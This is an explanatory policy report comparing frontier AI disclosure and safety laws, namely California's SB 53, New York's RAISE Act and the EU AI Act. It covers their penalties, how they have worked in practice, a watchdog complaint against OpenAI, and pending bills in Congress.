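A disclosure law can make unwilling companies disclose information and can punish companies that lie. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does both. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which is largely similar, applies from January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

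| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers publish? | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries where these help to reduce risk; the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Who checks? | The attorney general can sue, but nobody carries out routine inspections | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with lawsuits by the attorney general | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
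| What can a false statement cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is there a minimum safety standard? | No, but a company must follow its own framework | No | Partly: developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but set their own limits for acceptable risk |

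SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework close to binding. A company must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and publish its reasons when it makes an important change to the framework. It may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security. It must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

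From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries of these incidents without naming the companies. The summaries could help developers learn from one another's failures, as the anonymised reports on the nuclear industry's private website do. But without names, they will put little pressure on the worst performers.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a minimum standard by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

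The European code requires more than either state law. Developers that sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, to hold back a model that exceeds the limit, and in many cases to let independent evaluators test their models. They disclose mostly to the AI Office, and rivals see little of what it receives. The office can therefore correct a careless company directly, but other developers have less to copy. Meta refused to sign the code, though it still has to obey the act.

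The penalties also differ. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum is 3 per cent, or $600 million. A lawsuit in California could also embarrass a company and give its rivals and customers useful evidence, which adds to the deterrent.

A law like SB 53 may perversely encourage weaker commitments. It penalizes a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. A company that says only that it "may consider" pausing doesn't break that commitment if it continues, and a clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does would make some reductions lawful. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

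The timing offers only limited support for this worry. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses about competitors in early 2025, before California passed the law.

### Practice since the laws took effect

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under these rules so far. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had followed its framework. The dispute shows that compliance can depend heavily on how a framework is worded, but also that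 publishing one gives outsiders specific commitments they can accuse a company of breaking.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the deadlines in the American and European laws approached. Their grades barely changed. When the letter grades are converted to points, the five companies' average for safety frameworks rose from 1.90 in December 2025 to 1.94 in July 2026, while their average for information sharing fell from 2.28 to 2.20.

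Their average for risk assessment, which covers the testing that companies carry out, fell from 2.06 to 1.78. Reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people do harm. They also criticised OpenAI for finishing some external tests only after many of its staff had started using the model.

These comparisons cover only the first five months of SB 53, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August. The early evidence shows longer documents but not better testing, though it is too early to conclude that disclosure laws do not work.

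Meanwhile, the federal government has been assessing models without telling the public how. In June 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of concerns about hacking, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. The White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A government can stop a dangerous release this way, but developers cannot learn much from a standard they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

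### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had passed. All three go beyond disclosure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

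| Proposal | Who would test models? | Would it set a minimum standard? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes, models would have to meet standards set by the government |

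All three would provide the informed outsider that the state laws mostly lack. The SAFE AI Act would give that outsider the most power, because government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, so a company would pay for the harm itself, not only for false statements about its precautions.

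The same draft would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a requirement would avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement and also bind companies that did not want to join one. The draft is the only one of the three with a backer from each party.

The White House is moving faster than Congress on outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
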